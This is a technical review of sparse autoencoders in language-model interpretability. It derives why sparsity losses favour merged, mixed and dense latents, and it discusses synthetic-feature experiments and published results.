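# Merged, dense and dead latents in sparse autoencoders: artifacts of the sparsity objective or real structure?

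## How sparse autoencoders are trained and judged

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, to break that activity into parts a person can understand. Ideally each of the SAE's hidden units, called latents, stands for one concept that the larger network uses, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. In practice some latents blend several concepts (merged), some fire on a large share of all inputs (dense), and some never fire (dead). These latents could be by-products of how researchers train SAEs, or they could reflect real structure in the larger network. Telling the two apart requires knowing what the training rewards and how researchers check the result.

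### Activations, features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each of its layers, computes a list of numbers, called an activation vector, for every token. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer model whose activation vectors had 512 entries, one per neuron. These vectors are hard to interpret one neuron at a time. For example, one neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

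Many researchers therefore look for directions instead of neurons. On this view a feature, meaning something the network itself represents, corresponds to a direction in the space of activation vectors, and each vector is a weighted sum of the few features present:

$$x = \sum_j c_j f_j$$

Here $f_j$ is the direction of feature $j$ and $c_j$ is its strength, which is zero for most features on most inputs. For example, the vector at the token "Canada" might be the sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun" (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026, *Sparse but Wrong*).

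A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are *nearly* at right angles. A network that uses these extra directions holds its features in superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in tiny networks that had to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three, but when they were mostly absent, it stored more than two, no longer at right angles. Features stored this way interfere with one another, because one active feature looks like faint activity in its neighbours. However, rare features are seldom active together, and a nonlinear step can filter out small amounts of noise. Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it was very unclear how far these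 results carry over to real networks.

### The autoencoder and its loss

If a network does hold more features than dimensions, working out which ones are active means solving for more unknowns than there are equations. That would be hopeless in general. It becomes possible if only a few of the unknowns are nonzero, and this is the assumption behind the SAE. Its encoder computes a strength $a_i$ for each latent, and its decoder rebuilds the input from those strengths:

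$$a = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is one latent's encoder direction, which determines when the latent fires. The matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its decoder direction, which the latent adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ in proportion to $a_i$. The two $b$ terms are constant offsets, and $\sigma$ is a function that sets most of the strengths to zero. There are usually many more latents than dimensions. Bricken and colleagues used up to 256 times as many, and Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations (*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, 2024).

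Training adjusts all these weights to make a loss as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(a) + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. $S(a)$ penalizes latent activity, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity. Some designs drop the penalty and enforce sparsity through $\sigma$ alone. Some add the last term, an auxiliary loss that brings dead latents back into use. The features $f_j$ do not appear in the formula, so the loss does not directly measure whether the SAE recovers them. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) likewise treat recovery of the underlying structure as a separate endpoint from reconstruction and sparsity.

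### Four ways to enforce sparsity

The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active per input. L0 is hard to use as a training penalty because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves the count unchanged, so its gradient is usually zero and gradient descent can't reduce it. Four common designs avoid this problem in different ways.

Bricken and colleagues used the original recipe, in which $\sigma$ is a ReLU (negative numbers become zero) and the penalty is on the *sum* of the strengths, known as the L1 norm. The sum does have a slope, but it also penalises latents for firing strongly. For a single latent with a decoder direction of length one and a correct strength of $m$, the loss $(m-a)^2 + \lambda a$ is smallest at $a = m - \lambda/2$, so the latent comes out too weak by $\lambda/2$. Researchers call this shrinkage. Halving every strength and doubling every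 decoder vector would also halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, so researchers usually prevent this by holding the decoder vectors at length one.

TopK, which Gao and colleagues brought to language-model SAEs, has no sparsity penalty. It keeps the $k$ largest strengths on each input and sets the rest to zero, so L0 is $k$. The drawback is that a token that carries almost no information gets as many latents as a complicated one.

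*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) relaxed TopK's limit of $k$ latents per input by pooling the strengths from a batch of $n$ inputs and keeping the largest $n \times k$. Suppose $k$ is 2 and two inputs produce strengths of (9, 7, 6) and (2, 1, 0). TopK keeps 9 and 7 from the first and 2 and 1 from the second, whereas BatchTopK keeps 9, 7, 6 and 2. The average stays at $k$ latents per input, but the count for individual inputs ranged from one to more than 80 in the paper's experiments. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the comparison across the batch.

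*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduces JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own learned threshold. Strengths below the threshold become zero and strengths above it pass through unchanged, which avoids shrinkage. The penalty is L0 itself, the number of active latents. That count has no useful slope on a single input, so the training procedure estimates the slope of its average over many inputs. Raising a threshold slightly switches off the firings just above it, and the procedure can estimate how many there are and how much they help the reconstruction. The threshold settles where borderline firings reduce squared error by $\lambda$ on average.

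TopK and BatchTopK let a researcher choose L0 directly. With L1 and JumpReLU, the researcher chooses $\lambda$, trains the SAE, and then measures the resulting L0, so reaching a particular value takes several attempts.

### The proxy and the goal

For a given method and number of latents, lower L0 generally means higher reconstruction error. Researchers commonly compare SAEs by training each kind at several values of L0 and plotting reconstruction error against L0, which gives a sparsity–reconstruction curve. The design with the lowest curve counts as the best.

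An SAE can reconstruct activations accurately with few active latents and still reveal nothing about the network. Gao and colleagues give the extreme case of an SAE with unlimited latents, which could assign one to every possible activation vector and reconstruct everything perfectly with a single latent active. In SAEs of ordinary size, reconstruction error can still disagree with other measures of quality, though less severely. On Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU at every sparsity level they tried. But when they put the reconstructions back into the model, BatchTopK damaged its predictions less than JumpReLU did only at the sparsest setting.

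Goodhart's law is the adage "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", as worded in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024). For SAEs, the measure is low squared error at low L0, and the goal is latents that match the network's features. El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. The strong form is the concern for SAEs because a latent that combines features can lower the loss, so a correct dictionary can look worse than an incorrect one on the curve of error against L0.

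Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number that would show whether an SAE was working, but found none satisfactory. They relied instead on several measures, including firing frequency, the share of tokens on which a latent is active. Firing frequency is easy to measure and reveals two of the four kinds of latent that depart from the ideal.

A latent is usually called dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) describes one that tracks how far the current token is from the start of its sentence. Few latents are dense. Rajamanoharan and colleagues counted fewer than 80 in an SAE with about 131,000 latents, or under 0.06%. But a latent that fires on 10% of tokens fires as often as a hundred latents combined that each fire on 0.1% of tokens.

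A dead latent never fires on a large sample, such as the 10 million tokens Gao and colleagues use. The share of dead latents depends heavily on the network. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports almost none on GPT-2 and over 70% on the protein-structure model AlphaFold3, with identical SAE settings.

Merged latents are harder to spot because their firing frequency can look normal. A composed latent represents a combination of features and fires in place of the separate latents. Till (2024), in *do sparse autoencoders find true features*, gives the example of two features that often occur together, where one latent represents both. A mixed latent tracks a single feature, but its direction also contains components of other features that correlate with it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso imagine a latent for French poetry that includes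 a negative component of "Harry Potter" because the two subjects rarely occur together. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) named this kind of mixing "hedging" in *Feature Hedging*.

### Four tests for telling artifact from structure

Nobody has a list of the features inside a real language model, so researchers can't directly check whether an SAE has found them. The simplest alternative is to test SAEs on synthetic data. Researchers choose a set of directions, add them together at random to make artificial activation vectors, train an SAE on those vectors, and measure how closely its decoder directions match the chosen ones. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built synthetic data from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, made some features far more common than others, and gave each SAE the correct number of latents and the correct L0. All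 four SAE designs captured about 71% of the variance in the data, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features. TopK, the best, recovered 43%.

A failure like this shows that an SAE can go wrong even when a right answer exists, but not that real networks resemble the invented data. Success proves less than failure, which is why *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) describes its large set of planted features as a "controlled lower-bound test".

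One test that works on real networks is whether a latent persists across training runs. Researchers train several SAEs on the same activations, changing only the random starting weights (the seed) or a setting such as L0 or the number of latents, and check which latents reappear. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) paired up the latents of two such SAEs and called a pair shared if both its encoder and its decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means identical directions, 0 means right angles). With 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found a much higher rate across 96 SAEs on GPT-2, where a latent reappeared on average in about 75% of the other runs. Their SAEs had only about 16,000 latents, which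 probably explains part of the difference, since Paulo and Belrose found that overlap falls as the number of latents grows.

If a latent recurs across training runs, it is not an accident of its starting weights. It may still be an artifact, because every run minimises the same loss and can go wrong in the same way. Varying the settings helps test for this, since an error caused by a low L0 should disappear when L0 is raised. A latent that does not recur is not necessarily noise. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the latents that rarely recurred still occupied much the same subspace, or lower-dimensional region, in every run. The SAEs seem to have divided the same subspace differently.

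Sun and colleagues ran a more targeted test on dense latents. They took an SAE trained on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents' directions from every activation vector, and trained a new SAE on what remained. As a control, they did the same with an equal number of non-dense latents, since removing any subspace might change the result. If the training objective produces dense latents regardless of the data, the new SAE should learn new ones. If it doesn't, the original dense latents depended on something in the removed subspace. The test can show that a group of latents depends on a particular part of the activations, but not that the network uses that part or that the latents divide it up correctly.

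Whether the network uses a direction is a causal question. Bricken and colleagues pointed out that an SAE sees only activations, so its latents could in theory reflect patterns in the text that have no bearing on what the network does. To check, they set their Arabic-script latent to zero, and the model got worse at predicting Arabic characters. The SAE's reconstruction error should not affect such a comparison. Lamsiyah and colleagues give a formula for this, which in the notation above is $x' = x + W_{\text{dec}}(a' - a)$. The researcher changes the strengths from $a$ to $a'$ and adds only the resulting change in the reconstruction to the original activation.

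A clear effect shows that the direction can influence the output, but not that the network normally works that way. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues in which an edit changed a model's answer through a previously dormant pathway. The absence of an effect isn't decisive either, because a backup pathway can compensate for the loss of a feature that the network does use. Korznikov and colleagues found a more general reason for caution when they trained SAEs with some of the weights held at or near random values. These SAEs scored 0.73 on a test of causal editing, against 0.72 for fully trained ones. A mixed latent could also pass such a test, because its direction does contain a real feature.

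## What the training loss rewards

The loss has two terms, squared reconstruction error and sparsity, and a wrong dictionary (the set of decoder directions an SAE learns) can lower either. A latent for a combination of features can lower the sparsity term without changing the reconstruction. A latent that includes parts of other features can reduce the error when L0 is too low. And a penalty on L0 doesn't stop a latent from firing on half of all inputs, as long as each firing removes enough error. These three incentives arise under different conditions and have different remedies.

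We assume throughout that the feature directions are orthogonal and have length one. Each active feature has strength 1 unless stated otherwise, so leaving it out of the reconstruction adds 1 to the squared error.

### Combining features saves sparsity

Suppose feature $f_1$ occurs alone on 10% of inputs, $f_2$ occurs alone on another 10%, and both occur on 20%. An SAE with one latent per feature reconstructs every input exactly, and its L0 is 0.1 + 0.1 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.6. Now add a third latent for the pair, which fires in place of the two single latents whenever both features are present. The reconstruction is still exact, but inputs with both features now activate one latent instead of two, so L0 falls to 0.4.

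An L1 penalty also favours the pair latent. On a joint input, two separate latents each fire at strength 1, for a total of 2. The pair latent has direction $(f_1+f_2)/\sqrt{2}$, so it fires at only $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The average L1 penalty per input falls from 0.6 to 0.48. This follows from the triangle inequality, since the straight path to $f_1+f_2$ is shorter than the path along $f_1$ and then $f_2$.

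Till made this argument in February 2024, in *do sparse autoencoders find true features*. It comes with a condition on the encoder. If all three latents fire on joint inputs, there is no saving, so the single latents need inhibitory (negative) weights that switch them off when the other feature is present. One commenter asked Till which biases would make this work, since $f_1$ alone already has a component along $f_1+f_2$. Another reply supplied encoder directions that do the job. With suitable scaling and a ReLU, they give these strengths:

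| Latent | Encoder weights on $f_1$, $f_2$ | Bias | $f_1$ alone | $f_2$ alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ only | 1, −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $f_2$ only | −1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Pair | √2, √2 | −√2 | 0 | 0 | √2 |

Exactly one latent fires on each kind of input, but the biases work only for features of strength 1. If both features appear at strength 0.5, the pair latent receives √2 × (0.5 + 0.5) − √2 = 0, the other two latents also receive 0, and the SAE reconstructs nothing.

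TopK avoids this problem because it keeps only the $k$ latents with the largest pre-activations. Suppose $k = 1$ and each latent has an encoder direction equal to its decoder direction, with no biases and no inhibition. Let $m$ be any positive feature strength. When both features occur at strength $m$, the single latents have pre-activations of $m$ and the pair latent has $1.41m$, so TopK keeps the pair latent. When $f_1$ occurs alone at strength $m$, its own latent has a pre-activation of $m$ and the pair latent has $0.71m$, so TopK keeps the single latent.

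Unequal strengths make merging harder in every design. If the features have strengths $m_1$ and $m_2$, a latent pointing halfway between them leaves a squared error of at least $(m_1-m_2)^2/2$. If the two strengths vary independently around the same mean with standard deviation $s$, this minimum error averages $s^2$. The pair latent also saves one firing, which reduces an L0 penalty by $\lambda$, so using it lowers the total loss only if $\lambda > s^2$. At $\lambda = 0.1$, $s$ must be below about 0.32. The loss therefore favors composition most for features that occur together in fairly fixed proportions, which is the case Till started from.

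### How a pair can displace a rare feature

So far the pair latent has been added to a dictionary that still contains $f_1$ and $f_2$. If the SAE has no spare latents, the pair latent has to replace another one. Till's example has three latents and three features, with $f_3$ much rarer than the other two. The SAE can learn all three features, or it can learn $f_1$, $f_2$ and the pair and ignore $f_3$.

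Till argued this in words, but the exact condition is easy to derive for an L0 penalty. Let $P_1$ and $P_2$ be the shares of inputs on which $f_1$ and $f_2$ occur without each other, $P_{12}$ the share on which they occur together, and $P_3$ the share on which $f_3$ occurs, with strength $m$. The two dictionaries have these expected losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{correct}} = \lambda(P_1 + P_2 + 2P_{12} + P_3)$$

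$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = \lambda(P_1 + P_2 + P_{12}) + P_3 m^2$$

The dictionary with the pair has the lower loss when

$$\lambda(P_{12} + P_3) > P_3 m^2.$$

The left side is the sparsity penalty saved, counting one firing for each joint input and one for each appearance of $f_3$. The right side is the error from leaving $f_3$ out. With $P_{12} = 0.2$, $P_3 = 0.01$ and $m = 1$, using the latent for the pair gives the lower loss whenever $\lambda$ is above 0.048. An SAE with a spare latent would learn $f_3$ at any $\lambda$ below 1, because each firing would remove more error than it adds in penalty. Between 0.048 and 1, then, a latent for $f_3$ would lower the loss, but using that latent for the pair lowers it more. Under L1 the threshold is somewhat higher, about 0.08 ignoring shrinkage, because the pair latent saves 0.59 per joint input instead of 1.

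Lowering $\lambda$ is an obvious remedy, but Till doubted that any value would both preserve rare features and give sparse, interpretable latents. In the example, the safe range for $\lambda$ depends on how rare the feature is. If $f_3$ occurs on one input in 10,000, $\lambda$ has to be below 0.0005. A network whose features differ widely in frequency would need a $\lambda$ low enough for the rarest, and at that level the penalty hardly discourages unnecessary firings.

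The other remedy is to add latents. A fourth latent would capture $f_3$ if $f_1$ and $f_2$ always occurred in the same proportion. Suppose instead that they occur at 2:1 on 10% of inputs and at 1:2 on another 10%. The fourth latent could then be either a second pair latent, so that each proportion has its own, or a latent for $f_3$. By the same inequality, with 0.1 in place of $P_{12}$, the loss favors the second pair latent if $\lambda$ is above 0.091. Additional latents can therefore go to finer and finer combinations of common features before one captures a rare feature. Till added that even an SAE wide enough for everything would swamp researchers with combinations that differ only slightly.

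Till used this to reinterpret feature splitting, the tendency of wider SAEs to replace one latent with several narrower ones. In an SAE with 512 latents, Bricken and colleagues found a latent for the word "the" in mathematical prose. In one with 16,384, they found separate latents for "the" in complex analysis and "the" in topology and abstract algebra. They suggested that wider SAEs were getting closer to fine-grained features in the network. On Till's account, the network might have separate features for "the", for mathematics and for topology, and a wider SAE has room for rarer combinations of them.

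Both accounts predict splitting, so observing it doesn't favour either one. Till proposed checking whether the direction for "the" in mathematical prose is roughly the sum of the directions for "the" and for mathematical prose, using an SAE trained with an extra penalty for non-orthogonal decoder directions. Such a sum would be evidence for composition, though a network could also use that sum as a unit in later computation.

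### The limit of one latent per input

A reply to Till took the argument to the same extreme as Gao and colleagues did, an SAE with unlimited latents that uses a single latent for each possible input.

Till objected that an SAE with one hidden layer couldn't do this unless all inputs had the same length. A latent with a threshold just below 1 can pick out a single input of length 1. But an input of length 2 passes the same threshold if it lies within 60 degrees of the latent's direction, so it would activate a great many latents. The objection holds for SAEs whose latents have fixed thresholds, but not for TopK, where the latent best aligned with the input activates most strongly whatever the input's length. Gao and colleagues note that their TopK SAEs would be optimal at infinite width before any training, because random directions would already cover the whole space.

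The commenter did not think this made SAEs useless, because the extreme case needs exponentially many latents. At practical sizes, splitting features too finely might also be better than leaving several combined in one latent, since researchers could still trace a network's computations through the pieces. Till mostly agreed but pointed out that the pieces use up latents, so some rare features might not be represented at all, even in combination with others.

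### Mixing features reduces error

Composition reduces the number of latents that fire, even when the SAE could have fired more. Mixing happens when more features are active than the SAE can fire latents for. Some features then go unrepresented, and a latent that does fire can reduce the error by including a small part of a missing feature along with its own.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a version of this for an SAE with two latents, only one of which may fire on each input. The SAE has no biases, and its encoder directions equal its decoder directions. In their worked example, $f_1$ occurs alone on 40% of inputs, both features occur on 40%, and neither occurs on 20%. With the correct latents, the SAE reconstructs $f_1$ perfectly when it occurs alone. When both occur, it has to leave one out, which gives an error of 1, so the average error over all inputs is 0.4.

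Now tilt the first latent towards $f_2$, so that its direction is proportional to $0.6f_1 + 0.4f_2$. The error rises from 0 to 0.308 when $f_1$ is alone, but it falls from 1 to 0.077 when both features are present:

$$0.4 \times 0.308 + 0.4 \times 0.077 \approx 0.154$$

The tilted latent no longer reconstructs either kind of input exactly, but the loss is less than half of what it was. It is close to 0.153, the lowest loss that tilting this one latent can achieve.

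This example has a better dictionary that the paper doesn't consider. In the paper's dictionary, the second latent still points at $f_2$ but never fires, because $f_2$ never occurs alone. The better dictionary points the second latent at $f_1+f_2$ and returns the first to $f_1$. When $f_1$ is alone, the first latent reads 1 and the second 0.71. When both features are present, they read 1 and 1.41. The right latent is selected each time, and the error is zero. This dictionary satisfies all the theorem's restrictions, so the true optimum here is a clean latent plus a composed one, rather than the tilted latent that scores 0.154.

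Chanin and colleagues call the same pattern absorption when one feature is general and the other is a specific feature that occurs only with it. They give the example of a latent for US cities that fails to fire on New York and Detroit because latents for those cities fire instead. In the two-feature example, $f_1$ is the general feature and $f_2$ the specific one.

Mixing is the best option once $f_2$ also occurs alone, because there are then three kinds of input and only two latents. Suppose each kind occurs with frequency $p$. The correct dictionary then has an average error of $p$, compared with $0.5p$ for the dictionary $\{f_1, f_1+f_2\}$ and $0.38p$ for a dictionary with one clean latent and one tilted latent.

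More generally, suppose $f_2$ is alone no more often than $f_1$ is. The best dictionary keeps $f_1$ clean and tilts the other latent away from $f_2$ by an angle $\varphi$, where

$$\tan 2\varphi = \frac{2P_{12}}{P_2}.$$

If $f_2$ never occurs alone, the angle is 45 degrees and the latent is exactly the composed one. If $f_2$ occurs alone as often as it occurs with $f_1$, the angle is 32 degrees. The angle shrinks as joint inputs become rarer relative to inputs with $f_2$ alone, so in this small case, composed and mixed latents are two ends of one range.

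A third latent would bring the error back to zero, with one latent for each feature and one for the pair. This works only when there are few combinations. There are over 37 billion ways to choose 11 active features out of 50, so no realistic dictionary could have a latent for each combination. When L0 is too low and there are too many combinations, the SAE has to spread the missing features over the latents that do fire.

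A second theorem by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso covers any number of features and a TopK SAE whose $k$ is below the number of active features on some inputs. Start from the correct dictionary and add a small amount $\varepsilon$ of feature $j$ to the latent for feature $i$, keeping its length at one. The inputs that matter are those on which latent $i$ fires and feature $j$ is present, but latent $j$ didn't make the top $k$. Call this event $A$, and let $m_i$ and $m_j$ be the strengths of the two features. The slope of the expected error at $\varepsilon = 0$ is

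$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\varepsilon} = -2\,P(A)\,\mathbb{E}[m_i m_j \mid A].$$

On inputs in $A$, the error falls in proportion to $\varepsilon$. On all other inputs where latent $i$ fires, it rises in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$, which is much smaller when $\varepsilon$ is small. Suppose $A$ covers 10% of inputs, latent $i$ fires on another 30% without feature $j$, and all strengths are close to 1. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the first group lowers the average error by about 0.020 and the second raises it by about 0.003.

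The correct dictionary is therefore not even a local minimum. Better initial weights wouldn't help in this setting, because gradient descent would move away from the correct dictionary even if training began there.

### Where the theorem and the experiments disagree

In the formula for the slope, the product of the two strengths is positive because event $A$ requires both features to be present. Adding a little of feature $j$ should therefore always reduce the error, so latents should mix in *positive* amounts of any feature that sometimes occurs with their own, even if the two features are independent or anti-correlated.

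Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs on five planted features with L0 slightly too low, and varied the correlation between one feature and the other four. They found that mixing had the same sign as the correlation, with no mixing at zero correlation. In a remark after the proof, they write that correlation sets the sign of the average product, but an average of positive numbers can't be negative.

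The likely reason is that the theorem leaves out the bias terms, though the paper does not establish this. A decoder bias adds the same vector to every reconstruction, so it can supply the average amount of a missing feature. The latents then only need to correct for departures from that average, which can be positive or negative.

The simplest case to work out is an SAE with a single latent that fires at strength 1 exactly when $f_1$ is present, so that $f_2$ has no latent of its own. Without a bias, the error is smallest when the latent's $f_2$ component equals the probability of $f_2$ given $f_1$, which is never negative. With a bias, the best component is a difference:

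$$P(f_2 \mid f_1) - P(f_2 \mid \text{not } f_1)$$

This has the same sign as the correlation. Chanin and colleagues trained single-latent SAEs, which do have biases, on four such arrangements of two features:

| Relation between $f_1$ and $f_2$ | $P(f_2 \mid f_1)$ | $P(f_2 \mid \text{not } f_1)$ | Predicted without bias | Predicted with bias | Mixing observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | None |
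| $f_2$ only occurs with $f_1$ | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Positive |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | Positive, with a weak L1 penalty |
| Anti-correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.1 | Negative |

The prediction with a bias has the right sign in every row. In the independent case, the trained bias also contained $f_2$ at a magnitude of 0.2, equal to the frequency of $f_2$.

These SAEs had too few latents, whereas the five-feature SAEs had enough latents but too low an L0, so the match is only suggestive. Repeating the five-feature experiment with all biases fixed at zero would test the explanation directly. If it is right, independent features should then mix positively.

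The theorem implies that a low L0 is enough to make the correct dictionary unstable in an SAE without biases. In the SAEs that researchers usually train, the experiments suggest that instability requires both a low L0 and correlated features. The second condition may usually hold in language models, since Chanin and colleagues expect nearly every feature to correlate with some others.

### The price of a dense latent

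Whether a latent fires on a large share of inputs depends on how the sparsity penalty applies to firings. Composition and mixing don't explain it.

An L0 penalty adds $\lambda$ each time a latent fires, however strongly it fires. Take a latent that fires on a share $p$ of inputs, at strength $m$, and removes $m^2$ of error each time. Its net benefit is

$$p\,m^2 - \lambda p = p\,(m^2 - \lambda).$$

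The frequency multiplies both the benefit and the sparsity penalty, so it doesn't affect whether adding the latent lowers the loss. The condition is $m^2 > \lambda$ whether the latent fires on half of all inputs or on 0.1% of them. If the dictionary has room for only one more latent, though, the dense one lowers the loss far more. With $m = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, its net benefit is 0.45, against 0.0009 for the rare one. A low L0 limits only the total number of firings and doesn't guarantee that latents are selective, though researchers often assume it does. Fifty latents that fire on every input also give an L0 of 50.

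Frequency cancels out under an L1 penalty too, but L1 also penalizes strength, which matters for directions along which the activations vary a lot. Suppose $\lambda = 1$ for L0 and $\lambda = 2$ for L1, so that a latent starts to be worthwhile at strength 1 under both. Leaving out a direction of strength 5 adds an error of 25. Under L0, a latent for it improves the loss by 25 − 1 = 24. Under L1, the penalty grows with the latent's strength and shrinks its activation, so the improvement is only 16. L0 therefore rewards representing strong directions more than L1 does, and a strong direction that is also in use on most inputs gets a strong dense latent.

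The differences between training methods fit this account. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that JumpReLU and TopK SAEs have more latents that are active on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs do, which they trained with an L1 penalty. The difference was not consistent at a 1% cutoff, so the L1 penalty seems to reduce only the number of very dense latents.

Transformer Circuits, Anthropic's interpretability site, describes high-density latents as a common outcome of methods that reduce shrinkage. One of these methods replaces the L1 norm with a tanh function, which levels off and so penalizes a very strong firing only slightly more than a moderate one, similar to L0. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the penalty, because the designs also differ in other ways.

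TopK has no $\lambda$, but a dense latent still takes one of the $k$ places from other latents on every input where it fires. It keeps that place as long as it has a larger activation than the latent it displaces. TopK selects latents separately for each input, so how often a latent fires on other inputs has no effect.

### Why a signed direction takes two latents

The strength of a latent can't be negative. To represent a direction $d$ along which activations vary both ways, an SAE can use an antipodal pair, with one latent for $d$ and another for $-d$. This takes two latents but no extra firings, because the two are never needed on the same input.

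The alternative is to use one latent and shift the zero point. The decoder bias subtracts a constant amount of $d$ from every reconstruction, and a latent that is always on adds back the right amount. Suppose the activations along $d$ follow a standard normal distribution and the L0 penalty has $\lambda = 0.25$. The always-on latent then adds 0.25 to the loss on every input. With an antipodal pair, each latent needs to fire only on the 31% of inputs where its side exceeds 0.5, and the total, including the remaining reconstruction error, is about 0.19 per input. The gap is far wider under L1. The pair's combined strength averages about 0.8 per input without thresholds, while the always-on latent's strength averages about 3 if the shift is large enough to cover nearly the whole distribution.

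Both penalties therefore favour the pair in this example, and both of its latents are dense. The workshop paper *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that most latents active on over 10% of tokens have a partner pointing the opposite way, and that the two never fire together. Gao and colleagues had found opposite latents in SAEs trained on GPT-2 small and suspected an optimisation failure in which one latent cancels spurious firings of the other. Cancelling would require both to fire at once, so the workshop paper's finding helps to rule out this explanation.

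### When dense latents take over

With a large enough L0, an SAE can reach a low training loss with dense latents alone. Gao and colleagues point out that a TopK SAE could learn the $k$ directions along which the activations vary most, as principal component analysis does. Each direction needs a pair of latents, one for each sign, so this solution uses $2k$ latents, of which at most $k$ fire on any input. When $k$ equals the number of dimensions in the activations, it reconstructs any data perfectly, whether or not the network has sparse features.

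This solution is poor at low $k$. GPT-2 small's activations have 768 dimensions. If they varied equally in every direction, 32 directions would capture 4% of the variance, 256 a third, and 512 two thirds. Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, so the true shares would be higher, but the solution still needs a large $k$ to do as well as a sparse dictionary.

In GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues saw many dense latents from about $k = 256$, and especially at $k = 512$. At 512, adding more latents to the SAE also reduced the error much less than at lower $k$. One would expect this if the SAE had largely switched to principal directions, since 512 of them need only 1,024 latents and any others could reduce the error only slightly. Raising L0 removes the incentive to mix features, but raising it too far lets the SAE reconstruct the activations without finding sparse features.

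## Small experiments with known features

The derivations above identify dictionaries with a low loss, but gradient descent might never reach them. Training SAEs on data with planted features can test whether it does. The experiments below use only two to fifty features and mainly concern merged latents.

### Two pairs of features in a plane

The first test came a month after Till's post. In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) built inputs from two pairs of known features, $x_1, x_2$ and $y_1, y_2$. Every input contained exactly one $x$ and one $y$, much as an object has one shape and one colour, and all four combinations were equally common. A small network compressed the strengths of the four features into two numbers and reconstructed all four strengths from them. It stored $x_1$ and $x_2$ in opposite directions, and $y_1$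 and $y_2$ in opposite directions at right angles to the first pair, so the features formed a cross.

Each SAE had four latents and received only the two numbers as input. The correct answer was the cross, and the composed answer was the same cross turned by 45 degrees, with each latent halfway between an $x$ and a $y$. Anders and colleagues tried five learning rates and five L1 penalty weights.

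In one dataset, the two features in an input always had equal strength. At a typical setting, all five training runs favoured composed directions, and only one found any planted features. In another dataset, where the two strengths varied independently between 0 and 1, the SAEs learned the composed directions even more cleanly across almost the whole grid. Some runs with a high learning rate and a weak penalty found planted features, but other runs at the same settings reached a lower loss with composed ones.

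One commenter objected that the SAEs had simply found the data's own basis, because the principal directions of both datasets already lay at 45 degrees. The objection is right for the equal-strength data, where every activation vector lies on a diagonal of the cross. The diagonal directions also have the lower L1 penalty there, for the same reason the pair latent did earlier. Anders conceded that the true features of this dataset were not the ones the experimenters had in mind, so the SAE wasn't really learning composed features.

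For the independent strengths, the objection needs a correction. The activations fill a square, which has the same variance in every direction, so principal component analysis would have no preference for the diagonals. The L1 penalty does have one. With strengths $a$ and $b$, the total activation is

$$a + b \quad \text{(planted directions)}, \qquad \sqrt{2}\,\max(a, b) \quad \text{(diagonal directions)}.$$

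These average 1 and 0.94, so the diagonals lower the penalty by 6% and reconstruct the inputs just as exactly. In both dictionaries, two latents fire on nearly every input, so an L0 penalty would be about the same for both. The 6% reduction is much smaller than the 29% reduction on the equal-strength data, so the loss alone doesn't explain why the SAEs learned composed directions more cleanly when the strengths were independent.

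Another commenter went further and called the result a success, arguing that the experimenters could have generated the same data from the diagonal directions, so the SAE could not have determined which basis they chose. This is slightly too strong when the strengths are independent, because they are independent along the planted directions but not along the diagonals. The data then contain some information about the planted basis, but a sparsity penalty doesn't use it. Anders replied that learning another basis would matter in a language model, because if three latents stand for "the" in three different contexts, it is unclear how to recover a feature for "the".

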